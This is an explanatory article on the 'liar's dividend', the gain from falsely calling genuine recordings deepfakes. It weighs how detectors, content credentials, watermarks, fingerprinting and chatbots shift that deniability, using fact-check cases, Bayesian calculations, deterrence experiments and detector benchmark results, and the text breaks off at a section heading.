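# Do AI Verification Tools Shrink or Enlarge the Room for Plausible Deniability?

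## What does it mean to dismiss a genuine recording, and which tools can check it?

A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip that AI has made or altered so that it seems to record something real. AI can now produce convincing deepfakes cheaply and in large numbers. People may believe them, and once people know that deepfakes exist, a person caught on a genuine recording can also claim that AI made it. The liar's dividend is the benefit such a person gets from falsely calling genuine evidence fake. Verification tools look for traces of AI in a file or for a trustworthy record of its origin, so they ought to make such false claims harder to sustain. People disagree about whether they do, because the tools sometimes give wrong results or none, and because an attacker can tamper with the traces and records they check.

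In early February 2026 a video circulated that seemed to show Adams Oshiomhole, a Nigerian senator, on a private jet with a woman's feet resting on his lap. His media aide called the video AI-generated in a statement reported by Premium Times. The woman, a South African influencer, replied on Instagram that it was not. For *Oshiomole lied, viral video not AI-generated* (2026), the Nigerian fact-checking organisation Dubawa ran the clip through several tools. One from Attestiv found hardly any sign of face replacement, one from Tencent gave an inconclusive result, and another scanner could not process the video. Dubawa rated the senator's claim false, though it found only that the video was "likely real". Edo Broadcasting Service, in the state that Oshiomhole once governed, used AI-assisted tools and reached the opposite conclusion. It was 85 to 90 percent confident that the clip was synthetic,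 according to Gatekeepers News' *EBS Morning Drive Flags Viral Oshiomhole Jet Video With Lady As Deepfake*, but allowed that compression might explain some of the oddities it saw. Given the woman's statement and Dubawa's analysis, the video is probably genuine, but viewers who wanted to believe the senator could cite the broadcaster's result.

### What a denial has to achieve

Plausible deniability, applied to a recording, means that the person in it can call it fake and nobody can rule that out. The denial does not have to convince anyone, because supporters need only a reason to keep supporting the person, and an editor who cannot settle the matter by evening may hold the story. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara (2026) describes a growing benefit from denial and delay, even for people who did what they are accused of. Ferrara also writes that a public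 can go wrong by believing convincing fabrications or by believing nothing, including true evidence. Someone who falsely denies a recording benefits from the disbelief, which can arise simply because people are tired of trying to find out what is true.

Deniability is the room that doubt leaves for denying something, and the liar's dividend is what a liar gains by using it. But people who wrongly call a recording a deepfake are not always lying, nor are they always the person recorded. In September 2026 a community note on X (a correction that users write and attach to a post) wrongly called a video of the actor Mel Gibson criticising two California politicians a fake. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) traced the original to the summer of 2025, and six tools judged it real. A month later the Oregon Journalism Project retracted a story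 that a viral video of a county commissioner, Nafisa Fai, was a deepfake, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026). Such mistakes matter here because each one makes the next denial, honest or not, seem a little less unusual.

### Where the idea comes from

Two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, coined the phrase "liar's dividend". They first circulated the argument in July 2018 in *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018) and published the final version in the *California Law Review* in October 2019. Most of the harms they list happen because somebody believes a fake. The liar's dividend is an exception because the lie is a denial. An accused person can either produce a counterfeit that contradicts the accusation, which is risky because somebody may expose it, or simply denounce the genuine recording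 as a deepfake.

That second method works better the more the public knows about deepfakes. *Deep Fakes* argues that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger. A campaign that teaches people to distrust video will protect some of them from fakes, but it will also make them readier to doubt a genuine recording when its subject asks them to. Because the method relies on people knowing that fakes are possible, a liar could in principle benefit from it in a country where no deepfake had yet circulated.

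Denials of this kind are older than the technology. When Chesney and Citron were writing, "fake news" was already a stock reply to damaging reports, and they expected it to turn into "deep-fake news". Crying "fake news" attacks the outlet and works best on people who already distrust it, whereas blaming AI attacks the recording itself, so it can work on a viewer who trusts the broadcaster but thinks it fell for a forgery. The AI researcher Toby Walsh says in The Star's *Fake news?* (2025) that people caught on tape once had to own their words and no longer do.

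Fakes have also become common enough to make the excuse sound reasonable. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the British fact-checking charity examines. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, estimates in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. Someone who wants to deny a recording could cite either figure, but Full Fact chooses doubtful material to check, so its share does not represent the internet as a whole, and Farid's figure is one expert's estimate.

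### The tools

In 2019, Chesney and Citron thought it foolish to rely on technology to produce a debunking method good enough to contain the harm, and they quoted Farid's view that such a method was decades away. Fact-checkers and platforms now have five kinds of tools, which examine such different things that a result from one often cannot substitute for a result from another.

A detector is trained on examples of real and synthetic media. It uses patterns in a clip's picture or sound to estimate how likely it is that AI made or altered the clip, usually as a percentage. In October 2026 a video circulated of the philanthropist Susan Dell dancing in a red dress. Hive Moderation rated it 87.5% likely to be AI-generated and Sightengine rated it as high as 99%, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of Susan Dell Dancing Was AI-Generated* (2026). The case was easy because somebody had already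 posted the video on Instagram with AI disclaimers. Fact-checkers use detectors routinely, though Dubawa's staff complain that many newsrooms still struggle to get access to good ones. Detectors also make mistakes, and compression makes them less accurate.

Content credentials are a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, under an open standard called C2PA. Software reads this record, rather than judging the picture, and reports who signed it, what edits it lists, and whether anything has changed since the signing. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), lists cameras that can create such records, including the Google Pixel 10 phone and models from Nikon, Leica and Canon. Microsoft helped to found the coalition behind C2PA, so its researchers have a stake in the standard, but they are frank about its weak points.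 Ordinary camera metadata, such as the date and the lens, is unsigned, and anyone can edit it. Reading credentials takes no special expertise, and California's AI Transparency Act, as it stood in January 2026, will require large platforms to show this information to users from January 2027. The lack of a credential doesn't show whether a recording is genuine.

A watermark is a hidden signal that software places in media when it makes it, and a matching reader can find it later. Google's SynthID is the best known. When a video of a police officer freeing a bear cub from a highway barrier spread in October 2026, OpenAI's Verify tool found a SynthID mark in it, indicating that somebody had made it with OpenAI's tools (Lead Stories, *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub*, 2026). Some companies keep their readers in-house, some license them to journalists and platforms,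 and some open them to everyone. Young and colleagues want extra safeguards before a company opens its reader to the public, because an attacker can keep testing a file against it until the mark no longer registers. A reader can expose a fake, but it can do little to show that a recording is genuine, because it should find no mark in a genuine recording and also finds none in a fake from a generator that doesn't add one.

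Fingerprinting needs no preparation of the file. Software computes a short string of characters, a hash, from the picture or sound and compares it with a database of stored hashes. The result is either a match or no match. A "soft" hash survives small edits, so a cropped or recompressed copy still matches. Companies have used the method for years to block known images of child abuse, and mostly they are the ones who can run it, because they hold the databases. Two different files sometimes produce the same hash, so Young and colleagues advise a human review of every match and would reserve the method for manual investigations. In a dispute over a recording, fingerprinting can help by finding an older copy. In Chesney and Citron's opening case, from 2018, an original picture exposed a fake without the software. Somebody had doctored a picture of a Parkland school-shooting survivor tearing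 up a shooting target to make it look like the US Constitution. The fake was quickly debunked because the genuine picture was already in wide circulation.

The fifth kind is the general-purpose chatbot, which was not designed for forensics. Anyone can upload a clip, ask whether it is real and get an answer in sentences. In September 2025 President Trump posted a video of a US strike on a boat that he said carried eleven terrorists. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, disputed the video and attached what he said was a conversation with Google's Gemini, in which the chatbot called AI creation "highly likely", according to NewsNation's *Venezuelan official questions validity of recent US strike, citing AI*. An account on the site of Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, adds that Reuters ran a preliminary check with manipulation-detection tools and found no clear evidence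 of alteration, though Reuters had only low-resolution material. By the same account, Ñáñez admitted he had no proof but wrote that "one has to doubt", and doubt is enough for plausible deniability.

### Three questions that people confuse

Most disputes over whether a recording is genuine mix up three questions. Did AI make or change any part of it? Has anyone altered the file since some known moment? Is what people say about the recording true?

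Whether a file was edited or made with AI doesn't settle whether a claim about it is true. If a bystander films an assault on a dim street and brightens the clip with an AI tool, a detector may flag it and a credential may accurately list an AI edit, but the assault still took place. If a camera signs a video as it records and nobody alters the file, the credential is valid even if the scene was staged or someone later posts the video as footage of a different city. Young and colleagues note that validated provenance doesn't prove that content is true, and that how far to trust it depends on how far one trusts the signer. People can also edit a file without AI, for example in Photoshop.

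Detectors and AI watermarks address the question about AI. Content credentials mainly address alteration, and also origin to the extent that the signer is honest. A fingerprint match shows that two files look or sound alike. None of these tools can answer the question about truth, which takes witnesses, other footage, a place and a date, or a passenger willing to confirm that the recording shows the two of them on the plane. A chatbot will answer all three questions in the same confident tone, which is a large part of the problem with using one.

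Professional fact-checkers can often establish that a claim is untrue without settling how the clip was made. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, reviewed 112 of Full Fact's checks on content that AI might have produced. All 112 items were in some way false. The verdict was unequivocal that AI was involved in 33 of them, and "almost certainly" or something close to that in another 13. The other 66 checks used weaker words or did not assess the likelihood. Someone who wants to deny a genuine recording can exploit the same gap by treating "AI touched this file" as if it meant "this never happened". Young and colleagues expect most media to become a mixture of real and synthetic material, which would make the first statement true more often and the faulty inference easier to miss.

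### Two positions

Some people think that easy checking makes a false denial risky. When only a forensic laboratory could contradict a denial, a politician could make one and expect the news to move on. Now a fact-checker can put a clip through six detectors, as Lead Stories did with the Gibson video, and publish the results. A politician whose denial is disproved then has to explain both the conduct on the tape and the lie about it. Chesney and Citron's reasoning about counterfeit alibis supports this view, since they consider the tactic dangerous to use where somebody has the technical means to expose it, and those means have spread. Signed recordings would make a false denial riskier still, because the denier would have to explain away a particular camera's signature. But the argument depends on the check being correct and reaching the people who heard the denial.

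The opposing position is that every imperfect check gives a liar something to point to. This could be a false positive (a genuine recording that a detector reports as AI-made), a blank result or a missing credential. The liar can also try several tools and publish only the result that helps. Young and colleagues warn of reversal attacks, which make genuine media test as synthetic or synthetic media test as genuine. Adding an AI watermark to a real video is one example. They recommend that companies consider showing the public only high-confidence results and keeping weaker signals for forensic investigators. This is notable because people who build these systems are accepting that publishing an uncertain result can do harm. Ferrara likewise thinks that high-stakes decisions need more than probabilistic classifiers, and would add auditable records of origin and institutional safeguards for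 handling evidence.

Both camps would probably agree that a perfect tool would end the excuse and that a tool everybody knew to be worthless would change nothing. They disagree about the tools that exist, which are accurate enough to be cited but are sometimes wrong, and whose audiences often already prefer one answer. One camp argues that correct results accumulate over time, making an occasional false alarm easier to recognise as an error. The other argues that the accuser needs the results to agree while the denier needs only one exception, and that the election is over by the time enough results have accumulated. Experiments on how people react to such denials could settle part of this disagreement, but there are few of them. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found only one earlier series of studies that tested whether falsely blaming a deepfake benefits the person who does it.

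## When should a checking tool make a false denial harder?

Part of this disagreement is a matter of arithmetic. When a politician says that AI made a damaging clip, the denial is as credible as the clip is likely to be fake, given everything the audience knows. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, to work out how much a detector's result or a missing credential should change that probability. Real audiences don't calculate like this, but the calculation shows that an imperfect tool could not, on average, help a liar if everybody understood the tool.

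### What a single result is worth

Suppose that 20% of contested clips, meaning clips whose subjects deny them, are fake. That figure is made up, but it is close to the share of AI fakes in the material that Full Fact checks. Suppose also that a detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips and wrongly clears 5% of fakes. That is a good detector. Young and colleagues guess that proprietary detectors reach roughly 95% accuracy on familiar generators when nobody is trying to fool them, and off-the-shelf ones do worse.

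Out of 1,000 contested clips, 200 are then fake and 800 genuine. The detector flags 190 of the fakes and 40 of the genuine clips, so the probability that a flagged clip is fake is 190 in 230, or 83%. It clears the other 10 fakes and 760 genuine clips, so the probability that a cleared clip is fake is 10 in 770, or 1.3%.

For most people caught on a genuine recording, the check lowers the apparent chance that their denial is true from 20% to 1.3%. An editor who runs a clip only when the risk of a fake is below 5% would have held the story before the check and would publish it now. But the detector wrongly flags one genuine clip in twenty, and the subject's denial is then 83% credible. Averaged over all 800 genuine clips, the credibility of a denial falls from 20% to 5.4%.

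A flag is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the chance that a flagged clip is fake depends partly on how common fakes were to begin with. If only 5% of contested clips were fake, a "95% accurate" detector would flag as many genuine clips as fakes, so a flagged clip would be 50% likely to be fake, not the 95% that many people would assume.

### Ten detectors and one screenshot

Someone who wants to deny a genuine clip can run it through several detectors and post only a screenshot of one that calls it fake. If ten detectors each have an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one flags the clip is about 40% (one minus 0.95 to the tenth power).

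How much this should help depends on what the audience knows. People who think that the liar ran a single detector will give the denial 83%. People who know that there were ten, and that the liar would have shown any flag that came up, should reason differently. Nearly every fake would produce a flag somewhere in ten tries, but so would 40% of genuine clips. A flag therefore moves them only from 20% to 38%. The more detectors the liar tries, the less a single flag should count:

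| Detectors the liar runs | Chance of at least one flag on a genuine clip | Chance the clip is fake, if the audience assumes one detector | Chance the clip is fake, if the audience knows the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% | 52% |
| 10 | 40% | 83% | 38% |
| 20 | 64% | 83% | 28% |

With enough detectors, the figure in the last column returns to 20%, because a flag that anyone can get is not evidence. Selection helps the liar considerably when the audience assumes only one detector was used. If the liar stays silent whenever all ten detectors clear the clip, the average credibility of a false denial rises from 20% to about 45%.

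The obvious remedy is to ask the denier for the other nine results. Each clearance from an independent detector favours authenticity by 19 to 1, so nine clearances and one flag favour it overwhelmingly. The accuser doesn't need every tool to agree, although the denier would like the public to think so. But someone denying an actual fake would usually have nine or ten flags to show and no reason to hide them.

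Real detectors aren't independent, though, because developers train many of them on similar material and heavy compression can mislead several at once. Since their errors overlap, the tools tend to clear a genuine clip together, which leaves a liar fewer false flags to find. But they may also be wrong together, and then even a full and honest list of results supports the wrong conclusion.

Selective reporting can also happen without anyone intending to deceive. If thousands of people run a viral clip through whatever tool they have, some will get a flag, and those are the results worth posting. Viewers who see one of these posts can't tell how many people got no flag and didn't post.

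### When genuine clips start to carry signatures

Content credentials raise a different problem, because a missing signature is stronger evidence of a fake when more genuine clips are signed. Suppose again that 20% of contested clips are fake, and that nobody can put a valid signature on a fake. If half of the genuine clips are signed, then out of 1,000 clips, 400 are signed and genuine, and 600 are unsigned, of which 200 are fake. An unsigned clip therefore has a 33% chance of being fake. If 90% of genuine clips are signed, only 80 genuine clips are unsigned, along with the 200 fakes, and the chance rises to 71%.

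Signing therefore destroys the credibility of denying a signed clip, but it gives people recorded on unsigned clips a more credible denial than they had before signing began. Across all genuine clips, the average credibility of a false denial still falls, from 20% with no signing to 17% at 50% coverage and 7% at 90%.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, put detection and signing into one formula. It gives the probability that a clip is genuine when it has no signature and has passed a detector:

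P(genuine) = (1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) ÷ [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

Here π is the share of clips that are fake, c is the share of genuine clips with signatures, f is the detector's false positive rate, and s is the share of fakes it catches. The numerator represents the unsigned genuine clips that pass the detector, and the denominator adds the fakes that pass. With the numbers from the detector example and no signing, the formula gives 98.7%, leaving the 1.3% above.

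Darapaneni and colleagues assume in their examples that the detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. If no clips are signed and the detector catches 70% of fakes, a clip that passes is 97% likely to be genuine when 10% of clips are fake, and 88% likely when 30% are. A detector that catches 90% of fakes raises the 88% to 96%. But if 90% of genuine clips are signed, an unsigned clip that passes the better detector is only 69% likely to be genuine. Darapaneni and colleagues see this drop as a penalty for not signing rather than a flaw, and they expect campaigns to end up signing everything they want people to believe.

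A campaign will sign its own speeches, but a damaging clip usually comes from somebody else's phone, and the person shown in it benefits when the signature is missing. A careful audience would therefore ask how often clips of that kind carry signatures, which may be very different from the overall rate. If 90% of press footage were signed but only 10% of leaked phone videos, an unsigned leak would have a 22% chance of being fake, hardly more than before. Somebody who applied the press figure to it would put the chance at 71%. Experiments are needed to find out whether people draw any such inference from a missing credential.

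The formula also covers only clips that pass the detector, so it cannot describe a genuine clip that is wrongly flagged, which is the case that most worries people who think these tools help liars. Darapaneni and colleagues call one minus their probability the liar's dividend, but the liar's actual benefit also depends on how useful the doubt is and how damaging exposure would be. They acknowledge that their model assumes voters update their beliefs, and they read earlier research on fake news as showing that voters mostly don't. They think the harm in that case is that voters feel "licensed to disbelieve the genuine".

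### Why good evidence cannot favour the liar on average

In each of these examples, the average credibility of a false denial fell for an audience that knew how the evidence was produced. With other numbers it might have stayed the same, but it could not have risen. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) proved that the expected probability a Bayesian gives to the truth after seeing evidence is never lower than the probability she gave it before.

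Suppose an audience thinks a clip is 80% likely to be genuine. Across all contested clips, genuine and fake, its belief after the check must still average 80%, because if it could predict that its belief would rise, it should have raised it already. A result that raises belief in authenticity is, by definition, more common among genuine clips than among fakes. Genuine clips therefore get more than their share of the high beliefs and less than their share of the low ones, so the audience's average belief in them cannot fall below 80%.

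Let p be the starting belief that a clip is genuine and q the belief after the result. Among genuine clips, the average of q equals the average of q² over all clips, divided by p. Since q averages p over all clips, the average of q² is at least p², so the average of q among genuine clips is at least p. It equals p only when every result is just as common among fakes as among genuine clips, which would make the tool worthless.

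Francetich and Kreps's version in *Economics Letters* is stronger because it holds for the logarithm of the belief. On that scale, a fall from 50% to 5% counts as much as a fall from 10% to 1%, so a few disastrous errors weigh heavily. Even so, the expected movement is never away from the truth.

*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021) shows that, under standard assumptions about how results line up with the truth, when two people disagree, each expects a more informative test to bring the other's belief closer to their own starting belief. An accuser who is sure that a clip is genuine should therefore welcome a better test, and so should a subject who is sure that it is fake. With the 5% detector, a liar who knows the clip is genuine and agrees to one public test can expect the denial's credibility to fall from 20% to about 5%, while an honest denier can expect it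 to rise to about 79%. A person's willingness to accept an open test, announced before anyone knows the result, is therefore some evidence of honesty.

The theorem is about averages, so it doesn't protect every genuine clip, and the detector still flags one in twenty of them. A cautious liar could run a detector in private and deny the clip only if the detector flags it. In the example, 40 of the 800 people on genuine clips could then deny them with 83% credibility, and the other 760 would need another response.

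### What has to go wrong

The tools can therefore enlarge the room for denial overall only if the audience misunderstands their results. Hidden selection of results can cause this, as the ten detectors show, and so can simple misreading. For example, few genuine clips carry credentials in 2026. If 2% did, a missing credential should raise the probability that a clip is fake only from 20% to 20.3%, but a voter who hears "there's no credential on it" may take that as meaningful evidence of a fake.

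Manipulation works in much the same way. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who feeds a real image into an AI generator, gets a similar synthetic one, and uses a detector's correct verdict on the copy to dispute the original. Suppose liars managed a trick like this with half of the genuine clips they contest. An audience unaware of the trick would on average give their denials a 44% chance of being true, more than double the original 20%. An audience that knew how common the trick was would give a denial only a 31% chance when the clip was flagged as fake, and on average the liars would be slightly worse off than with no detector.

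The last way a checking tool can help a false denial is by raising suspicion. Publicity for detectors and credentials reminds people that fakes are common, a side effect of public education that Chesney and Citron warned about. Any rise in suspicion helps someone who denies an unchecked clip. For checked clips, suspicion would have to rise a lot to cancel the tool's benefit. With the 5% detector, the share of contested clips the public believes are fake would have to rise from 20% to about 78% before the average false denial was as credible as it had been with no detector. The damage from suspicion therefore falls mostly on recordings that are never checked, or whose check never reaches the audience.

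False denials also become somewhat less credible as they become more common. If there are 100 fakes, all denied by their subjects, and 1,000 genuine damaging clips, 400 of them denied, then a fifth of the denied clips are fake. If 800 of the genuine clips were denied, the share would fall to a ninth, and a sensible audience would take the next denial less seriously. This effect, like everything in this calculation, depends on the audience noticing.

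### When a lie pays

A false denial is worth the risk when the chance that people believe it, multiplied by the gain from their belief, is greater than the chance that somebody refutes it, multiplied by the penalty for being caught. Checking tools can change both chances. Suppose that without them a denial has a 20% chance of success and a 10% chance of refutation. The lie is then worth the risk unless the penalty is more than twice the gain. If the tools cut the chance of success to 5% and raise the chance of refutation to 60%, the lie is worth the risk only when the penalty is less than a twelfth of the gain. These numbers are invented, but they show how strong the deterrent could be.

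A better checking tool does not always deter false denials. If a politician's supporters don't mind the lie, there is almost no penalty for being caught, so a higher chance of being caught makes little difference. The denial may also help the politician before an election and be refuted only afterward. And someone already facing ruin over what is on the tape may have little to lose by lying about it.

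There is some evidence that exposure damages reputations. *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) reports three studies of misinformation about abortion, a topic on which people are hard to persuade, in which fact-checks lowered people's opinion of the political figures who had spread it. The effect of corrections may fade, however. An article on the 2020 US election reported that fact-checks still influenced people more than two weeks later, but *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* withdrew that conclusion while keeping the finding that the influence lasts for one week.

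The most direct test of whether the threat of a check changes what politicians say predates deepfakes. Nyhan and Reifler ran a field experiment before the November 2012 election, described in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (2014) and published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2015. They randomly divided 1,169 state legislators, from nine US states with a local affiliate of the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, into three groups. Between August and October, one group got three letters explaining that PolitiFact was active in their state, that a bad rating could do damage, and that politicians who lie put their careers at risk, "but only when those lies are exposed". The letters enclosed two examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "pants on fire". A second group got letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, to control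 for the effect of knowing they were being watched. The third group got nothing.

Nyhan and Reifler then counted the legislators who, before election day, either received a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse or had their accuracy criticized in the press. This happened to 5 of the legislators who got the warning (1.3%) and 22 of those in the other two groups combined (2.8%), so the rate was about 55% lower among the warned legislators. They got about as much press coverage as the others, so they don't seem to have simply made fewer public statements.

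This is encouraging, but it rests on 27 legislators. Four more cases in the warned group would have removed most of the difference. The main p-value, 0.028, is one-sided, so it counts only chance results in the predicted direction. Doubling it gives 0.056, just over the usual threshold. For PolitiFact's ratings alone, the difference was not statistically significant. The study also measured public criticism rather than lying, and Nyhan and Reifler allow that legislators may have made fewer specific claims.

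The letters made legislators think about being fact-checked without making a fact-check any more likely. A detector or signature that a politician has never heard of will not discourage a lie, even if it could later prove the lie false.

The closest thing to a replication is an Italian study that used actual fact-checks, *Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026). It followed 55 members of parliament for sixteen weeks in 2021. Each week for ten weeks, the fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica published a check on one member and tagged that person on Twitter. The researchers picked the member at random from those who had said something incorrect the week before. The checked politicians afterwards made fewer incorrect statements, by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. To test whether chance could explain the drop,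 the researchers randomly reassigned the checks among the eligible politicians 1,100 times, and no reassignment produced a drop as large.

They think Nyhan and Reifler's letter mixed too many messages to show which one politicians were responding to. Their own study has the opposite limit, since it measures only the effect of being checked, among politicians who were all already subject to fact-checking. It also found that checked politicians made fewer statements overall, and that a larger share of those were too vague to verify. They did not make more correct statements.

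A politician on a genuine recording could also switch from flat denial to insinuation. A fact-checker can test the claim "AI made this", and a refutation would be embarrassing. "One has to doubt", as the Venezuelan minister wrote about the boat strike, gives a fact-checker much less to refute and may do nearly as much to keep supporters on side. If checking tools mostly cause this switch, the number of provable lies could fall while the room for denial stays about the same.

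Young and colleagues report an internal Microsoft analysis of 14 kinds of risk, including the liar's dividend. Microsoft assessed whether provenance records, watermarks and fingerprints would discourage attackers or help platforms block their content. For some of the risks, it expected each method to reduce harm only a little, though combining methods might add something. The paper gives no figures and doesn't name those risks, so the liar's dividend may or may not be one of them. The deterrence it describes is also aimed at people who make harmful content, and a person who falsely denies a genuine clip hasn't made anything.

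## How far can AI detectors be trusted about a genuine recording?

The calculations in the last section assumed a detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips and wrongly clears 5% of fakes. Some tools came close to that false-flag rate in tests published in 2025 and 2026, but the 5% rate for missed fakes now looks far too low. In one 2026 test on images that had circulated online, every tool missed at least a third of the fakes. A clearance is therefore much weaker evidence than those calculations implied, and a flag can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the tool.

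### What the score means

During training, a detector gives each example file a score between 0 and 1, and developers adjust the software until most fakes score near 1 and most genuine files near 0. A new clip's score reflects how much it resembles the training fakes in whatever features the software has come to rely on. A website may display a score of 0.98 as "98% likely AI".

A score of 98% is a probability only if 98 of every 100 clips with that score are fake. That depends on how common fakes are among the clips people check, and on how closely those clips resemble the training material. Developers can calibrate scores by comparing them with known answers and rescaling them, but the results are reliable only for files like those used for calibration. Users usually can't tell whether theirs is similar. GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year* notes that most online tools don't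 publish enough about their training data to make a score interpretable.

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 tools on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 of them fake. TruthScan, a commercial detector, scored only 28 of the fakes above 0.5, the usual cut-off. Of the 72 images it scored below 0.5, 51 were fake, so a score of "30% likely AI" from this tool would have been poor evidence that an image was genuine. The scores were still informative, because a randomly chosen fake scored higher than a randomly chosen genuine image 92% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on this measure, which is called the AUC.

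Vendors also calculate their scores in different ways, so Sightengine's 99% for the Susan Dell video isn't necessarily stronger evidence than Hive's 87.5%.

Somebody has to choose the score above which a detector labels a recording fake. A lower threshold would have let TruthScan catch more fakes, but a low enough one would also flag genuine images. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) defines as the point where false acceptances and false rejections are equal. Users don't have to run a detector at that point, and a newsroom that mainly fears discrediting a genuine leak should set a higher threshold, even though it will miss more fakes.

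An overall accuracy figure doesn't show how often a detector misjudges genuine images. In Deshmukh and colleagues' test, software that called every image fake would have been 79% accurate. One free detector reached 81% while flagging 19 of the 21 genuine images as fake, and the general-purpose model GLM-5.2 flagged all 21 and still scored 71%. Missing fakes is also a common failure. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty detectors on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 generated images. Seven of them recognised at least 96% of the genuine images but at most 5.5% of the generated ones. Such a detector will rarely flag a genuine photograph, but its clearance doesn't help to show that the photograph is genuine, because it would clear nearly all fakes too.

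### Photographs and video

Young and colleagues' guess of 95% accuracy was for proprietary detectors. For off-the-shelf image detectors on hard test sets, they cite precision below 70%, which means that more than three in ten flagged images were genuine. They also describe a paradox in which people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining errors do more damage. They worry most about missed fakes, but the same reasoning applies to genuine recordings wrongly flagged as fake.

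Detectors also lose accuracy as generators improve. Hashmi and colleagues tested twenty detectors on ten image generators released between 2022 and 2026. The best detector's accuracy fell from 99.5% on the oldest generator to 76% on the newest.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the test that best resembles a real dispute. It contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for a claim about a public event, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers checked each label against a source, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. The last two columns of the table are ratios. A 19 under "flag" means that the tool flags fakes 19 times as often as genuine photographs, and a 19 under "clearance" means that it passes genuine photographs 19 times as often as fakes.

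| Tool | Fakes caught | Genuine photographs flagged | Weight of a flag | Weight of a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector assumed in the last section | 95% | 5% | 19 | 19 |
| Ten conventional detectors (average) | 28% | 12% | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Six AI models trained for forensics (average) | 39% | 18% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Eight general-purpose AI models (average) | 52% | 6% | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (best overall) | 60% | 1.6% | 38 | 2.5 |

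A flag from the best tool is stronger evidence than the last section assumed. But a clearance from that tool would lower a 20% suspicion that a recording is fake only to about 9%, compared with 1.3% for the detector assumed in that section. A clearance from a conventional detector would hardly change the suspicion.

These rates also make it easier to try detectors until one gives the desired result. The ten conventional detectors each flagged between 2% and 26% of the genuine photographs as AI. If their errors were independent, at least one would flag a given genuine photograph 72% of the time, compared with the 40% calculated earlier for ten detectors that each err 5% of the time. Their errors probably overlap, so the true figure should be lower, but someone who wants a screenshot of an "AI" result still has a good chance of getting one.

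Hashmi's and Yu's tests both included the detector OmniAID. On generators outside its training data, it caught 92% of fakes and flagged 5.2% of genuine images. On the circulating images, it caught 31% and flagged 5.8%. Although its false positive rate barely changed, a flag became much weaker evidence that an image was fake, because the detector caught far fewer fakes. Another detector, PGC, also caught fewer fakes on the circulating images, and its false positive rate tripled to 15%.

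The general-purpose models did better partly because they used more than the pixels. Kimi K3 flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire and cited the sign's survival of the blaze. When Yu and colleagues cropped away the surrounding post from 126 fakes, the share GPT-5.6 caught fell from 62% to 34%. Checking a picture against the news is useful, but it provides a different kind of evidence from a forensic trace, and the person reading the verdict may not know which kind was used.

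The genuine photographs in this test were mostly favourable cases, since they came with photographers' credits or archive records. A clip that has passed through several phones may be wrongly flagged more often. Deshmukh and colleagues tested the five commercial detectors on smaller and rougher images. The detectors made 5 false flags in 105 judgements on genuine pictures, close to 5%, all from the two tools that caught the most fakes. The other three flagged none of the 21 genuine images, but a tool that wrongly flags 13% of them in the long run would still have about a one in twenty chance of that result.

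Video detectors seem to be less reliable. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators to make 2,420 synthetic versions of 271 genuine clips of people speaking in public. Nine published detectors had AUCs between 44% and 70% on this material, compared with 76% to 94% on an older collection. On videos from the Grok Imagine generator, one detector's AUC was 14%, meaning it usually gave a genuine clip a higher fake score than an actual fake. Any threshold that caught those fakes would also have flagged most of the genuine clips.

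Shykula and colleagues attribute much of this to the training data for all nine detectors, a collection of manipulated faces published in 2019. Retraining the best detector on one new generator raised its AUC to at least 93% on three commercial generators that were not in its training data. Retraining it on a different generator lowered its average, so new data can help, but not predictably. Its developers would also have to keep retraining it.

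Detectors also do worse on files from social media. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) found that the AUC of open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, compared with the academic collections on which their developers had tested them. Commercial systems did better, but none reached 90% accuracy on the same files, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). For AI-generated videos of crisis events, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) found detectors weak at thresholds strict enough to keep false positives rare, which is the setting that matters most to somebody holding a genuine recording. Results like these may explain why the 21 experts surveyed by Loth, Kappes and Pahl in *The Verification Crisis* (2026) rated detection the least effective of five remedies for disinformation.

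### What happens to a file on the way

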